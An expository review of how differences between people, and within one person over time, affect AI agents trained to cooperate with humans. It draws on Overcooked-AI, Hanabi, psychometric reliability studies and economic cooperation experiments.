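# Human behavioural variability and agents that cooperate with people

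## What does it mean for an agent to cooperate with people it has never met?

Human behavioural variability covers differences between people and differences in how the same person acts from one occasion to the next. Both cause problems for artificial agents that share a task with people, such as self-driving cars in mixed traffic, service robots or computer-controlled teammates in a video game. Engineers commonly train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that are rewarded. An agent that has practised with a single partner, or with a few similar ones, learns habits that suit those partners but often fail with somebody new.

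*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) gives the example of a person and an agent cooking in one kitchen. One soup is ready to serve and a second pot still needs onions. Given the kitchen's layout, the team does best if the person brings an onion and the agent plates the soup. But if this person always fetches the plates, an agent whose practice partners all did the efficient thing will go for a plate too, and neither will bring the onion.

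Another person in her position might have fetched the onion instead. Stable differences between people are called between-person variation. The person who fetched the plate may also change her behaviour. She may get tired, or she may notice that the agent keeps bringing plates and fetch the onion next time. Differences in one person's behaviour across moments, days or situations are called within-person variation.

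### The game and its score

The standard model of such a kitchen is a two-player cooperative Markov game. At each time step the game is in some state s, which records everything that matters, including where the cooks stand, what they carry and how full the pots are. The players choose actions a₁ and a₂. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) gives the probability that the next state is s′, and a reward function r(s, a₁, a₂) gives the points earned. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the two actions. "Cooperative" means that both players receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The return is the total reward the team collects in one game, r₀ + r₁ + r₂ and so on to the last step, although researchers often give later rewards slightly less weight during training.

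A policy is a rule π(a | s) that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. When players cannot see the whole state, the policy depends on what the player has seen and done so far. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses this more general version. A policy that takes in the history of a game can respond to a partner's habits without further training.

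S(agent, partner) is the expected return when the two play together, meaning the average over many games. The best response to a partner is the policy with the highest S(agent, partner). Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that a partner with a fixed policy is part of the environment. Finding a best response is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

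The difficulty is supplying the partner. Training takes more practice than any person would put up with: Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, allow 100 million turns in the version of their benchmark that is meant to reward economy. Engineers therefore often turn to self-play, in which the agent's only partner is a copy of itself. Self-play looks for the policy that maximises

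S(agent, agent),

whereas an agent that will work with the public should maximise

the average of S(agent, person) over all the people it will meet.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these goals can be. Suppose a soup earns 20 points if one cook fetches the plate and the other the onion, and nothing if both fetch the same thing. The agent and its partner can get full points with the agent on onions and the partner on plates, or the reverse. Self-play settles on one of these arrangements more or less by luck and scores 20 points a soup either way, so the designer can't tell from the score which one the agent has learned. But if seven people in ten fetch plates and the other three fetch onions, an agent that learned to fetch onions averages 14 points a soup with them, while one that learned to fetch plates averages 6.

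It also matters whether people differ from one another or each person varies from soup to soup. If seven people in ten always fetch plates and the other three never do, an agent can watch what the person does for the first soup and take the complementary job from then on, so its average climbs towards 20. If every person fetches plates for a random seven soups in ten, the first soup doesn't help predict the second, and the average stays at 14 for an agent that commits before the person moves. A count of how often people fetched plates would be the same in both cases.

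Each of the two perfect arrangements is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if both partners use it. The usual check for private conventions is cross-play, in which researchers run the same training several times from different random starting points and then pair agents from separate runs. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each run settles on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Cross-play is easy to run because it needs no people. A large drop from the self-play score is a clear warning, but a small drop is weaker evidence that the agents will work well with people. If every run in the invented kitchen produced an agent that brings plates when paired with a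 person, and agents from different runs shared a way of dividing the work among themselves, cross-play would be perfect and people would still get 6 points.

Researchers who want a more human-like training partner usually begin with behaviour cloning. They record people playing, then use supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts a person's action from the state of the game. The resulting model can serve as a human proxy, a stand-in for people in training or in tests. However, a clone that sees only the present state, fitted to the pooled games of the ten imaginary cooks, would choose at random, fetching plates seven times in ten. It would turn differences between people into inconsistency within one artificial player, so an agent that trained with it would gain nothing by learning to identify its partner.

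### Overcooked-AI and Hanabi

Most experiments in this field use one of two games. Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, as a setting where coordination is hard but reinforcement learning still works. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. A player can step in four directions, stand still, or "interact" with the tile in front to pick something up or put it down. Onions and dishes never run out, so only time is limited. Carroll and colleagues measured the total reward over 400 time steps. The five classic layouts make different demands on the players.

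| Layout | What the two cooks have to manage |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Sharing a tight space without bumping into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Choosing the jobs that each cook's position favours |
| Coordination Ring | Travelling between opposite corners without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Working out a joint plan, since neither cook can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Discovering that it pays to pass onions over the counter rather than carry them round |

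Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players play as one team. The deck holds 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour, from 1 up to 5. Each player holds five cards, or four in a game with four or five players, and can see everyone's cards except their own.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. This uses one of the team's eight information tokens, and the team regains a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. A played card stays on its stack if it is the next one needed; otherwise it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the third life is gone, or one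 round after somebody draws the last card. The team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores 0 if it has lost all three lives. Much of the research before 2019 instead counted the cards played before the last mistake, so older scores are not directly comparable.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need. Good players make up the difference by asking why a teammate chose one hint over another. A player who hears "this card is red" when the team needs a red 1 will probably play the card, since the teammate had little other reason to mention it. Agents that train together can instead invent arbitrary codes. Carroll and colleagues cite a pair that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

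But people also have their own codes. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected human games from an online community. Its players share a set of techniques, the H-Group conventions, that a newcomer to Hanabi would not know either, and they mix these techniques differently from game to game.

### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Researchers have framed the problem of cooperating with an unknown partner in two ways. The older is ad hoc teamwork. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a study of cooperation between language models, traces it to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005. In 2010, *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, by Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, formally posed the challenge of building an agent that can cooperate with many types of unfamiliar teammates when no one can settle the team's strategy in advance.

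Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, reduce the problem of working with unfamiliar teammates to three assumptions. The agent has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates beforehand. It cannot change their policies, though its actions may influence what they do and they may learn on their own. The agent and its teammates share an objective, though some teammates may have other interests that do not conflict with it. These assumptions are a fair description of working with people, whom no designer can retrain.

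Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner without practising together first. Hu and colleagues introduced the term with people among the intended partners, but their formal definition is narrower. In it, several designers agree on a learning algorithm and nothing else. Each trains an agent separately, and the agents then play one game together. Each agent's partner is therefore new to it, but was built for the same test by the same method.

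A toy game shows how much this condition matters. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The nine are unlabelled, so two strangers choosing among them would match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. If each knows that the other reasons the same way, both should pull the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out. Each self-play training run instead settles on one of the nine. Treutlein and colleagues observe that an ad hoc agent trained to suit a population of these self-play agents would therefore choose at random among the nine. The 0.9 lever is the right choice with a partner who reasons the same way, but it scores 0 with a self-play partner.

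People fit neither description neatly. Nobody optimised them for the test, and they bring associations from outside the game. Hu and colleagues mention the well-known puzzle of where to look for a friend lost in New York City, which people can solve because some places mean more to them than others. The narrow definition excludes such shared associations. Mirsky and colleagues classify zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players receive identical rewards. The broader term seems safer for people. Dizdarević and colleagues likewise treat coordination with humans as a form of ad hoc teamwork, and in 2025 they still called it a significant open challenge.

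### The research agenda of 2018 to 2020

Lanctot and colleagues reported in 2017 that agents can overfit to one another, meaning that they learn the quirks of their training partners instead of the task. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) showed this effect clearly in a small cooperative experiment with no human participants. Three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each, and each agent developed a favourite during joint training. The researchers then replaced two of the agents with simple programs that each went to a fixed landmark. In the run they present in detail, one trained agent completed the task in 78% of games when its favourite landmark was free, but in only 5% and 2% of games when it had to take one of the others. Matiisen and colleagues concluded that agents need a variety of training partners, but said it was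 unclear how to produce that variety automatically.

A year later, Carroll and colleagues tested agents with people. An agent trained with a model cloned from human play scored higher with real players than self-play agents did. They then proposed four lines of further work.

The first suggestion was better human models. A cloned model makes errors in situations its data do not cover, and reinforcement learning will exploit those errors. The model could include assumptions about how people reason, or be retrained repeatedly on fresh games between people and the current agent. The second was to put several human models into the population of partners with which an agent trains. Each model need not be accurate, as long as together they cover the range of human behaviour. The third was adaptation at test time. An agent could start with models fitted to different people in the data, work out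 during play which one its new partner most resembles, and act accordingly. Alternatively, a policy could be trained to adjust quickly to anyone. The fourth was to use networks with memory or an explicit model of how people learn, because real players change as they get used to the agent, while the cloned model had a fixed policy.

The second and third proposals deal mainly with between-person variation. Only the fourth deals directly with within-person variation, and only with the part that comes from learning. None of the proposals covers a player who is tired or distracted.

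In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) placed these questions in a much wider programme organised around four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and rules. Overcooked-AI and Hanabi are examples of what they call pure common interest, where commitment matters less because nobody has a motive to cheat. They argued that machine learning researchers had focused too much on contests. By their count, 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on conflicting interests, against 2% in economics.

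Dafoe and colleagues noted that children cooperate differently from adults, and that people in the eastern United States cooperate differently from people in Peruvian communities. A machine is more likely to succeed with people if its design takes account of their habits of thought, culture and personal preferences. They gave the example of self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers who inch forward at intersections.

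## How much do people differ from one another, and how much from themselves?

In the invented kitchen, one soup was enough to predict the next if each cook stuck to one job, but it didn't help if every cook chose a job afresh each time. Real people fall between these extremes. To find out where, psychologists record many people on many occasions and divide the variance in their scores (the average squared distance from the mean) into differences between people and differences within each person.

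Suppose a researcher times how long different cooks take to deliver a soup, in several kitchens and on several days. Each time is a sum:

time = overall average + person + situation + person × situation + occasion + error

The person term is how much slower or faster this cook is than other cooks on average. The situation term is how much this kitchen slows everybody down. The person × situation interaction is this kitchen's effect on this cook in particular. A narrow corridor, for example, might hold up one cook and suit another. The occasion term covers anything particular to the day, such as a bad night's sleep. The error term is the imprecision of the measurement. If the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance.

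To separate all these terms, a researcher has to put the same people in several kitchens, test them in each kitchen on different days to tell the interaction from the occasion, and take at least two measurements a day to tell the occasion from error. Many studies do less and treat everything except the person term as within-person variance.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that lies between persons:

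ICC = variance between persons / (variance between persons + variance within persons)

Suppose the cooks' own averages have a variance of 4, and each cook's times vary around that average with a variance of 6. The ICC is 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4. Someone who doesn't know who is cooking can only predict the overall average, with a typical error (the standard deviation) of √10, or about 3.16 seconds. Someone who knows the cook's own average will still typically be off by √6, or about 2.45 seconds, which is only about 23% less. In general, the reduction in error is 1 − √(1 − ICC), so halving the error requires an ICC of 0.75.

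An agent has to estimate a person's average from what it has seen of them, and the best estimate combines that record with the average for everybody. With the same variances, observing one soup cuts the error by about 8%, and observing five cuts it by about 17%.

A low ICC can mean that people are inconsistent, that they are alike, or that the measure is noisy. If the variance between cooks were 1 instead of 4, the ICC would fall to 0.14, although each cook would be as steady as before. If 5 of the 6 units of within-person variance came from an unreliable stopwatch, the cooks themselves would be very consistent, and a perfect stopwatch would give an ICC of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

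Latent state-trait theory, which Rolf Steyer and other psychologists developed around 1990, separates real change from measurement error. It treats a score as the sum of a stable trait, a deviation on this occasion, and error. Suppose the trait has a variance of 4, and the within-person variance of 6 consists of 4 from the occasion and 2 from error. Two measurements on the same day share both the trait and the day's deviation, so they correlate at (4 + 4) / 10 = 0.8. Measurements on different days share only the trait, so they correlate at 4 / 10 = 0.4. The difference between the two correlations, 0.4, is the occasion's share of the total variance, and the remaining 0.2 is error. An agent could use the occasion part. For example, if a cook is slow for the first two soups today, she will probably be slow for the third. But unless everyone was in the same situation, the occasion part also includes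 the effects of the situation and of each person's reaction to it.

### Traits and momentary behaviour

Psychologists argued for decades about which of these components matters most. *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics* describes one view that each person acts similarly over time, so it makes sense to describe people by general traits such as extraversion. The opposing view is that situations do most to determine behaviour, so psychologists should explain how much each individual varies. Walter Mischel's criticism of trait psychology in 1968 intensified the disagreement.

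Experience sampling gave both sides better data. In this method, people report what they are doing and feeling at that moment, several times a day for days or weeks. Psychologists call what these reports capture personality states, which have the same content as traits but last only a short while, so a shy person can be in a talkative state. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites ICCs between 0.18 and 0.33 for states on the Big Five, the five broad traits most widely used in personality research. In a six-day study of more than 900 people, *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* found that differences between people accounted for 16% (extraversion) to 26% (neuroticism and agreeableness) of the variance. The rest was variation within each person, but it includes measurement error, so people are probably somewhat steadier than these figures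 suggest.

That looks like a victory for the situation side, but averages behave very differently from single moments. If the occasions are independent, the ICC of an average over k of them is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

If a single moment has an ICC of 0.2, the average of 20 moments has an ICC of 0.83. *How Stable, Really?* describes experience-sampling studies by William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher that fit this pattern. People repeatedly rated their own behaviour over the previous half hour. Their behaviour varied more within people than between them, yet a person's standing on a trait predicted their overall level of the matching behaviour.

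Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of states. Extraverts and introverts both act talkatively at times and quietly at others, but they differ in how often. Suppose two people are one standard deviation above and one below the average in extraversion, with a momentary ICC of 0.2 and bell-shaped distributions of equal width. If we pick a random moment for each, the introvert will be acting more extraverted than the extravert about 24% of the time. If we compare their averages over 20 moments, the order reverses less than once in a thousand. So one side of the old dispute was right about averages and the other about moments. A cooperating agent needs to know about both, because it has to respond to what its partner does next as well as to what that partner generally does. A fixed trait profile, like those researchers give to language models that simulate people, describes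 the centre of each distribution but not its spread.

Whole trait theory, the later version of the idea, adds the explanation that a person's states change because of their goals and how they interpret the situation. There is much stronger evidence for Fleeson's distributions than for this explanation, since goals and interpretations are harder to measure. The width of the distribution also differs from person to person, so some people are easier to predict than others.

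### Why well-known tasks can measure individuals poorly

Self-ratings measure behaviour indirectly, and an agent sees only actions. Laboratory tasks record actions directly, but many of them don't distinguish reliably between people. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested students on seven classic tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears and are slower when the word spells out a different colour. This effect replicated in every attempt in one large multi-laboratory project, yet the size of a person's slowdown had an ICC of only 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another. In the flanker task, where people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the symbols around it, the ICCs were 0.40 and 0.57.

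One of the most extreme results came from a task with large letters made up of small ones. People reliably respond faster to the large letter, and the group's average advantage was similar in each session. But the ICC for this advantage was 0, so the size of a student's advantage in the first session did not predict its size three weeks later. The same students also filled in a questionnaire on impulsiveness, which had ICCs of 0.70 to 0.91.

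Hedge and colleagues attribute the paradox to how psychologists choose tasks. An experiment gives a clear result when everybody reacts in the same way, because differences between participants blur the average effect. Psychologists have therefore tended to keep tasks on which people differ little, which lowers the ICC because those differences form its numerator. Subtracting one reaction time from another, as in the Stroop slowdown, lowers it further by removing a person's general speed, which is one of the more stable things about them. In the first group of students, flanker reaction times had ICCs of 0.74 and 0.66 in the easy and hard conditions, against 0.40 for the difference between them.

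Low reliability makes it harder to predict from a short test how someone will play with an agent, because it weakens the correlations a researcher can observe. The expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other), so two measures with reliabilities of 0.4 would correlate at only about 0.4 even if they reflected the same ability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes modified tasks that force people to process the conflicting information and that give reliable estimates for individuals in fewer than 100 trials. So some of the low reliability figures reflect the design of the tests more than the inconsistency of people.

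### Seven tasks for twelve weeks

Two test sessions can't show whether a score changed because the measure is noisy or because the person changed. In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024) gave 90 adults seven online tasks every week for 12 weeks. Participants spread the tasks over three days a week, and each day began with a 36-question survey about their mood and health.

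Besides measuring accuracy and speed, the researchers took an established mathematical model of decision-making for each task and fitted its parameters to each person's choices each week. The models had 19 parameters in all, including the discount rate, which describes how much less a person values money if it will arrive later.

| Task | What the participant did | Parameters, with median ICC |
|---|---|---|
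| Go/No-go | Learned from points when to press a key and when to hold back | Lapse rate (random responses) 0.45; urge to press for rewards and freeze at threats 0.48; weight of neutral outcomes 0.65; general bias towards pressing 0.66; learning rate 0.90; weight of rewards and punishments 0.99 |
| Two-armed bandit | Chose between two slot machines | Weight on estimated value 0.49; on relative uncertainty 0.61; on total uncertainty 0.62 |
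| Random dot motion | Judged which way a cloud of dots was moving | Amount of evidence required 0.56; time spent on seeing and pressing 0.68; speed of gathering evidence 0.73 |
| Numerosity comparison | Judged which of two groups had more coins | Imprecision in judging number 0.81 |
| Lottery ticket | Chose a safer or a riskier gamble | Consistency of choice 0.90; attitude to risk 0.95 |
| Intertemporal choice | Chose less money now or more later | Consistency of choice 0.91; discount rate 0.93 |
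| Change detection | Judged whether two sets of coloured squares matched | Noise in the mental image 0.96; threshold for reporting a change 0.96 |

Schurr and colleagues give the overall range as 0.49 to 0.99, but their task-by-task results include medians of 0.45 and 0.48. These figures appear to come from the same analysis, so 0.45 to 0.99 is the safer summary. People's attitudes to risk and delay barely changed over three months, but how they explored the slot machines was much less stable.

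To test whether noisy measurement could explain the lower values, the researchers simulated 90 artificial players whose parameters never changed. They analysed the simulated choices in the same way and got ICCs close to 1 for every parameter, so the method should have shown it if people had been equally constant. This is good evidence that the participants changed, but it assumes that the models describe human decisions correctly. If they don't, the mismatch could also look like change from week to week.

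The exact ICCs are less certain than the conclusion that people changed. In the main analysis, the researchers assumed that each person's weekly values cluster around that person's own average, which pulls each person's weekly estimates towards one another. When they dropped this assumption and treated every session as if it came from a different person, every ICC fell, most to below 0.5. The risk figures also exclude 32 participants who nearly always chose the safe ticket, and the Go/No-go figures exclude 24 who did not learn the task.

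A further model divided the changes among practice, mood and noise. For each parameter,

value in week t = baseline + p(1 − t^−b) + v × valence + a × arousal + noise

Valence is how positive the person felt that day, and arousal is how keyed up they felt. The practice term starts at zero in week 1 and gradually levels off. With b = 1, half of the possible change has happened by week 2, three quarters by week 4 and about 92% by week 12. Schurr and colleagues then took the standard deviation of each term over the weeks and divided it by the sum of all the standard deviations. The resulting shares differ from shares of variance. If practice and mood each had a standard deviation of 1 and noise had 2, noise would have a share of 50% but would account for two thirds of the variance.

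Practice affected nearly all the parameters, and where its effect was clear, it accounted for a median of 21% to 52% of the change. Choices generally became less random, even in tasks with no right answer. Mood had a detectable effect on only three parameters, accounting for about 6%, 13% and 14% of the change. When people felt better, they made fewer random responses in the Go/No-go task but chose less consistently between money now and money later. For most parameters, much of the change was noise, meaning anything the model could not explain. The model assumed that mood affects everyone in a similar way, so if a good mood made one person careless and another careful, that difference would also have counted as noise.

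A model fitted to people's first attempts may not describe their later behaviour. The established model of the Go/No-go task matched the first session well but failed to capture behaviour over the full 12 weeks, and the researchers had to change how it handled neutral outcomes. None of the seven tasks involved a partner, so the figures do not measure how consistent people are when they cooperate.

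### When the task changes, so do the parameters

Schurr and colleagues repeated the same tasks, which leaves open how far a person's parameters carry over to a new one. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in a single session. A central parameter in such tasks is the learning rate α in the rule

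new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

With α = 0.77, one surprising outcome moves the estimate 77% of the way to that outcome. With α = 0.07, it hardly moves.

These were in fact the average learning rates from good outcomes in two of the tasks. The high value came from a game in which a gold coin lay in one of two boxes and the correct box changed without warning, so reacting at once was the better strategy. The low value came from a task in which people memorised which button went with which picture. The third task fell in between, at 0.22. The standard deviations between people within a task were 0.09 to 0.18. Every parameter the researchers compared varied more between tasks than between people.

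People's rank as faster or slower learners carried over from one task to another only to a limited extent. After Eckstein and colleagues allowed for age, learning rates from good outcomes predicted one another weakly between similar tasks (regression coefficients of 0.13 and 0.23) and not at all between the two least similar tasks. Learning rates from bad outcomes followed opposite paths with age in different tasks. To check that their method could detect consistency, the researchers simulated players who used the same parameters in every task. The method did detect it, and for most parameters and pairs of tasks, people were clearly less consistent than the simulated players.

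In terms of the variance components, the shift in averages is an effect of the situation, and the change in people's ranks suggests an interaction between person and situation. However, the model for the memory task also included working memory, which accounted for some of the learning, so "learning rate" may not have meant the same thing in each task. Either way, a designer who measures someone's learning rate in one game has little basis for assuming it will be the same in another.

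### Averages that describe nobody

A pattern across people may not hold within each person. For example, experienced cooks may move quickly and rarely collide, while beginners move slowly and clumsily. Across the group, faster cooks collide less, but any one cook who hurries will probably collide more. An agent that learned the group pattern and urged its partner to speed up would make collisions more likely.

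Group results carry over to individuals only if the process is ergodic, meaning that a snapshot of many people has the same statistics as a long recording of one person. That requires everyone to follow the same process and the process to stay the same over time. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) doubted that human behaviour often meets these conditions. In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, they compared group and individual statistics in six sets of repeated measurements and found that the variance in individuals was up to four times as large as in groups.

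*Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes an example in which comparisons across people always showed that those who felt more fear avoided more. Within individuals, the link varied widely. Some people showed no connection, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

Some averages describe a typical person fairly. The Stroop effect is one example, because most people show it. But *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* points out that researchers often report that participants as a group judged one thing worse than another without saying how many of them did. The cloned model of the ten imaginary cooks made the same error by fetching plates seven times in ten, although no single cook did so.

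### Four forms of within-person variation

An agent mainly needs to know whether a partner's inconsistency was predictable. Four forms of within-person variation differ in how predictable they are.

Random noise is the variation in how one person acts from moment to moment when their state and situation stay the same. An agent can't predict a particular slip, but it can learn how often slips occur and allow for them. People also seem to differ in how much they vary in this way. *Protocol and preregistration for the CODEC project* (Coolen, van Langen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a long-term study of how children's performance fluctuates, reports from earlier work that people who vary more from trial to trial on one task tend to do so on others, although this link is much weaker than the link between average scores on different tasks. Some apparent noise may be deliberate. A person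 trying out several strategies looks erratic for a while and may then settle on a better one.

Learning shifts behaviour in a consistent direction. The change is usually fastest at the start and then levels off, as the effect of practice did in the 12-week study, so a person's first games are a poor guide to later ones. An agent that gives equal weight to all its observations of a player will keep treating them as a beginner after they have improved.

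Mood, fatigue and distraction last for minutes or days, and while they last, a person's recent behaviour is a better guide than their long-run average. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026) tested models in which mood is a running total of good and bad outcomes, with each outcome counting for less as time passes. For example, an outcome that lost a fifth of its weight on every trial would keep about a third of it after five trials. When 163 volunteers repeated the tasks two weeks later, their baseline mood and the weight they gave to outcomes were reasonably stable. The effect of mood on behaviour is harder to predict. Coolen and colleagues cite a study that found four groups of people: those who performed more erratically in a bad mood, in a good mood, or in both, and those who were barely affected.

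Finally, people's behaviour varies because they react to the situation. This kind of variation is the most predictable if the agent knows what the person is responding to, but otherwise it looks like noise. In a shared task, some of a partner's apparent inconsistency is a response to what the agent has just done. For example, a cook might fetch a plate whenever the agent heads for the onions, and an onion whenever it heads for the plates. She would seem to choose at random to anyone who watched only her.

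## Which differences between people matter when they cooperate?

Most of the measurements so far came from people acting alone. People can differ in more ways when they have a partner. Suppose a cook in the shared kitchen keeps leaving the onions to the agent. She may not care how many soups the team serves, or she may expect the agent to fetch the onions anyway. She may have worked out that the agent will see her heading for the plates and change its plan. She may find the controls difficult and stick to the shorter route, or she may be used to friends who always divide the work this way. An observer can't tell from one soup which explanation is right, but the explanations lead to different behaviour over a longer game.

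| Source of difference | What a partner would see |
|---|---|
| Willingness to cooperate | Little effort for the team whenever effort costs something, even if the partner does a fair share |
| Expectations about others | Behaviour that changes once the partner proves the expectation wrong |
| Depth of strategic reasoning | Moves that fit what the partner is about to do, and not just what the partner did last |
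| Skill | Slow routes, collisions and failed attempts with any partner, usually fewer with practice |
| Learned conventions | Smooth play with partners who share the habit and repeated clashes with those who don't |

### Conditional cooperators and free riders

Economists study willingness with games in which each person earns more by leaving the work to others. The best known is the public goods game. In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) used in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a joint project. A player who contributes g₁ tokens earns

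20 − g₁ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

Each contributed token costs its owner 1 and pays 0.4 to each of the four players, or 1.6 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 tokens, against 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute everything earns 44, and the others earn 24 each. Someone who cares only about their own earnings should therefore contribute nothing.

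A player who contributes nothing may be selfish, or may be happy to match the others but expect them to give nothing. Fischbacher and colleagues separated these two motives with the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in every possible case. In their experiment, 44 students in Zurich filled in a table with 21 rows, giving their own contribution if the other three players in their group averaged 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. The students also made one ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would do. A die then picked one player in each group whose table would count, while the other three players' ordinary contributions counted, so any row could cost real money. They played only once, so nobody could gain from building a reputation.

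Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% were free riders, who entered zero in every row. Another 14% roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Most conditional cooperators slightly favoured themselves, and only 11.9% of their entries were higher than the average they were responding to.

Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and found broadly the same pattern. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the pooled shares as 61.3% conditional cooperators, 19.2% free riders and 10.4% with the hump-shaped pattern. The share of conditional cooperators is larger than in the original sample of 44, but a sample that small can easily be ten percentage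 points off.

These types help explain why contributions usually fall when a group plays repeatedly. Suppose three players each give what the others averaged in the previous round, and the fourth is a free rider. The three each give 10 tokens in the first round. Each then sees that the others averaged (10 + 10 + 0) / 3, or about 6.7 tokens, and gives that amount next. Their contributions shrink by a third every round and reach about 1.3 tokens by round six. An agent that joined at that point would probably take all four for free riders, although three of them would match a generous partner.

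The strategy method may mistake confusion for a willingness to cooperate, according to *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022). A player who doesn't see how to earn the most might copy the others' contribution in each row and would then look like a perfect conditional cooperator. All the students in Zurich answered ten test questions correctly before playing, but someone can calculate payoffs without noticing that contributing nothing earns the most in every row. Hausladen and colleagues describe a widely accepted view that contributions come from a mixture of confusion and concern for others, although researchers still dispute the proportions. The distinction matters to a partner because a confused player may stop contributing once they understand the game.

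People also differ in how they react when their partners contribute unevenly. *Human cooperation in groups* (van den Berg, Molleman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 240 participants, mostly students, that compared responses to groups with the same average contribution, such as three partners who gave 10 tokens each and three who gave 0, 10 and 20. Of the participants who didn't simply ignore their partners, which was all but a few, 39.9% tended to give less to the uneven groups and 25.2% tended to give more. Those who gave more to uneven groups had also contributed 72% more in ten earlier rounds with changing partners. One idle team member may therefore discourage some teammates but not others.

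### The same people in four games

A public goods game always rewards free riding, so it can't show what the same people do when cooperation is risky or when it is in everyone's interest. *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that covered all three situations with 541 visitors to a fair in Barcelona. Two players chose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. They earned 10 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned S points and the defector T. The researchers varied S from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15, which produced four kinds of game.

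| Game | Payoffs | The players' problem | Choices to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | T below 10, S above 5 | None, since cooperating earns more whatever the partner does | 80% |
| Stag hunt | T below 10, S below 5 | Cooperating together is best for both, but cooperating alone is worst | 46% |
| Snowdrift | T above 10, S above 5 | Each wants the other to be the one who cooperates, but both lose most if neither does | 40% |
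| Prisoner's dilemma | T above 10, S below 5 | Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, but both would gain by cooperating | 29% |

Participants made between 13 and 18 decisions, each with a new random partner and new payoffs. Their points earned them tickets in a lottery for shopping vouchers. The researchers calculated how often each person cooperated in each kind of game and used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar rates, without specifying any types in advance.

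The algorithm sorted participants into five groups. The largest (30%) cooperated only in harmony games, and only when a lone cooperator would earn at least as much as the defector. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues called them "envious" because they gave up points to stop a partner from getting ahead. "Pessimists" (21%) cooperated in harmony and snowdrift games, while "optimists" (20%) cooperated in harmony and stag hunt games. The "trustful" (17%) cooperated in almost every game. The remaining 12% cooperated about half the time in every game, and the researchers left this group undefined.

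Optimists and pessimists may want the same thing and differ only in what they expect. If a player is certain that the partner will cooperate, cooperating earns 10 and defecting earns T, so a player who wants the most points should cooperate whenever T is below 10, as the optimists did. If the player is certain that the partner will defect, cooperating earns S and defecting earns 5, so the player should cooperate only when S is above 5, which is the pessimists' rule. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues instead describe the two groups as more and less willing to take risks. The players' choices fit either explanation, but an agent could distinguish the two by cooperating reliably with the same person, since a mistaken expectation should then fade.

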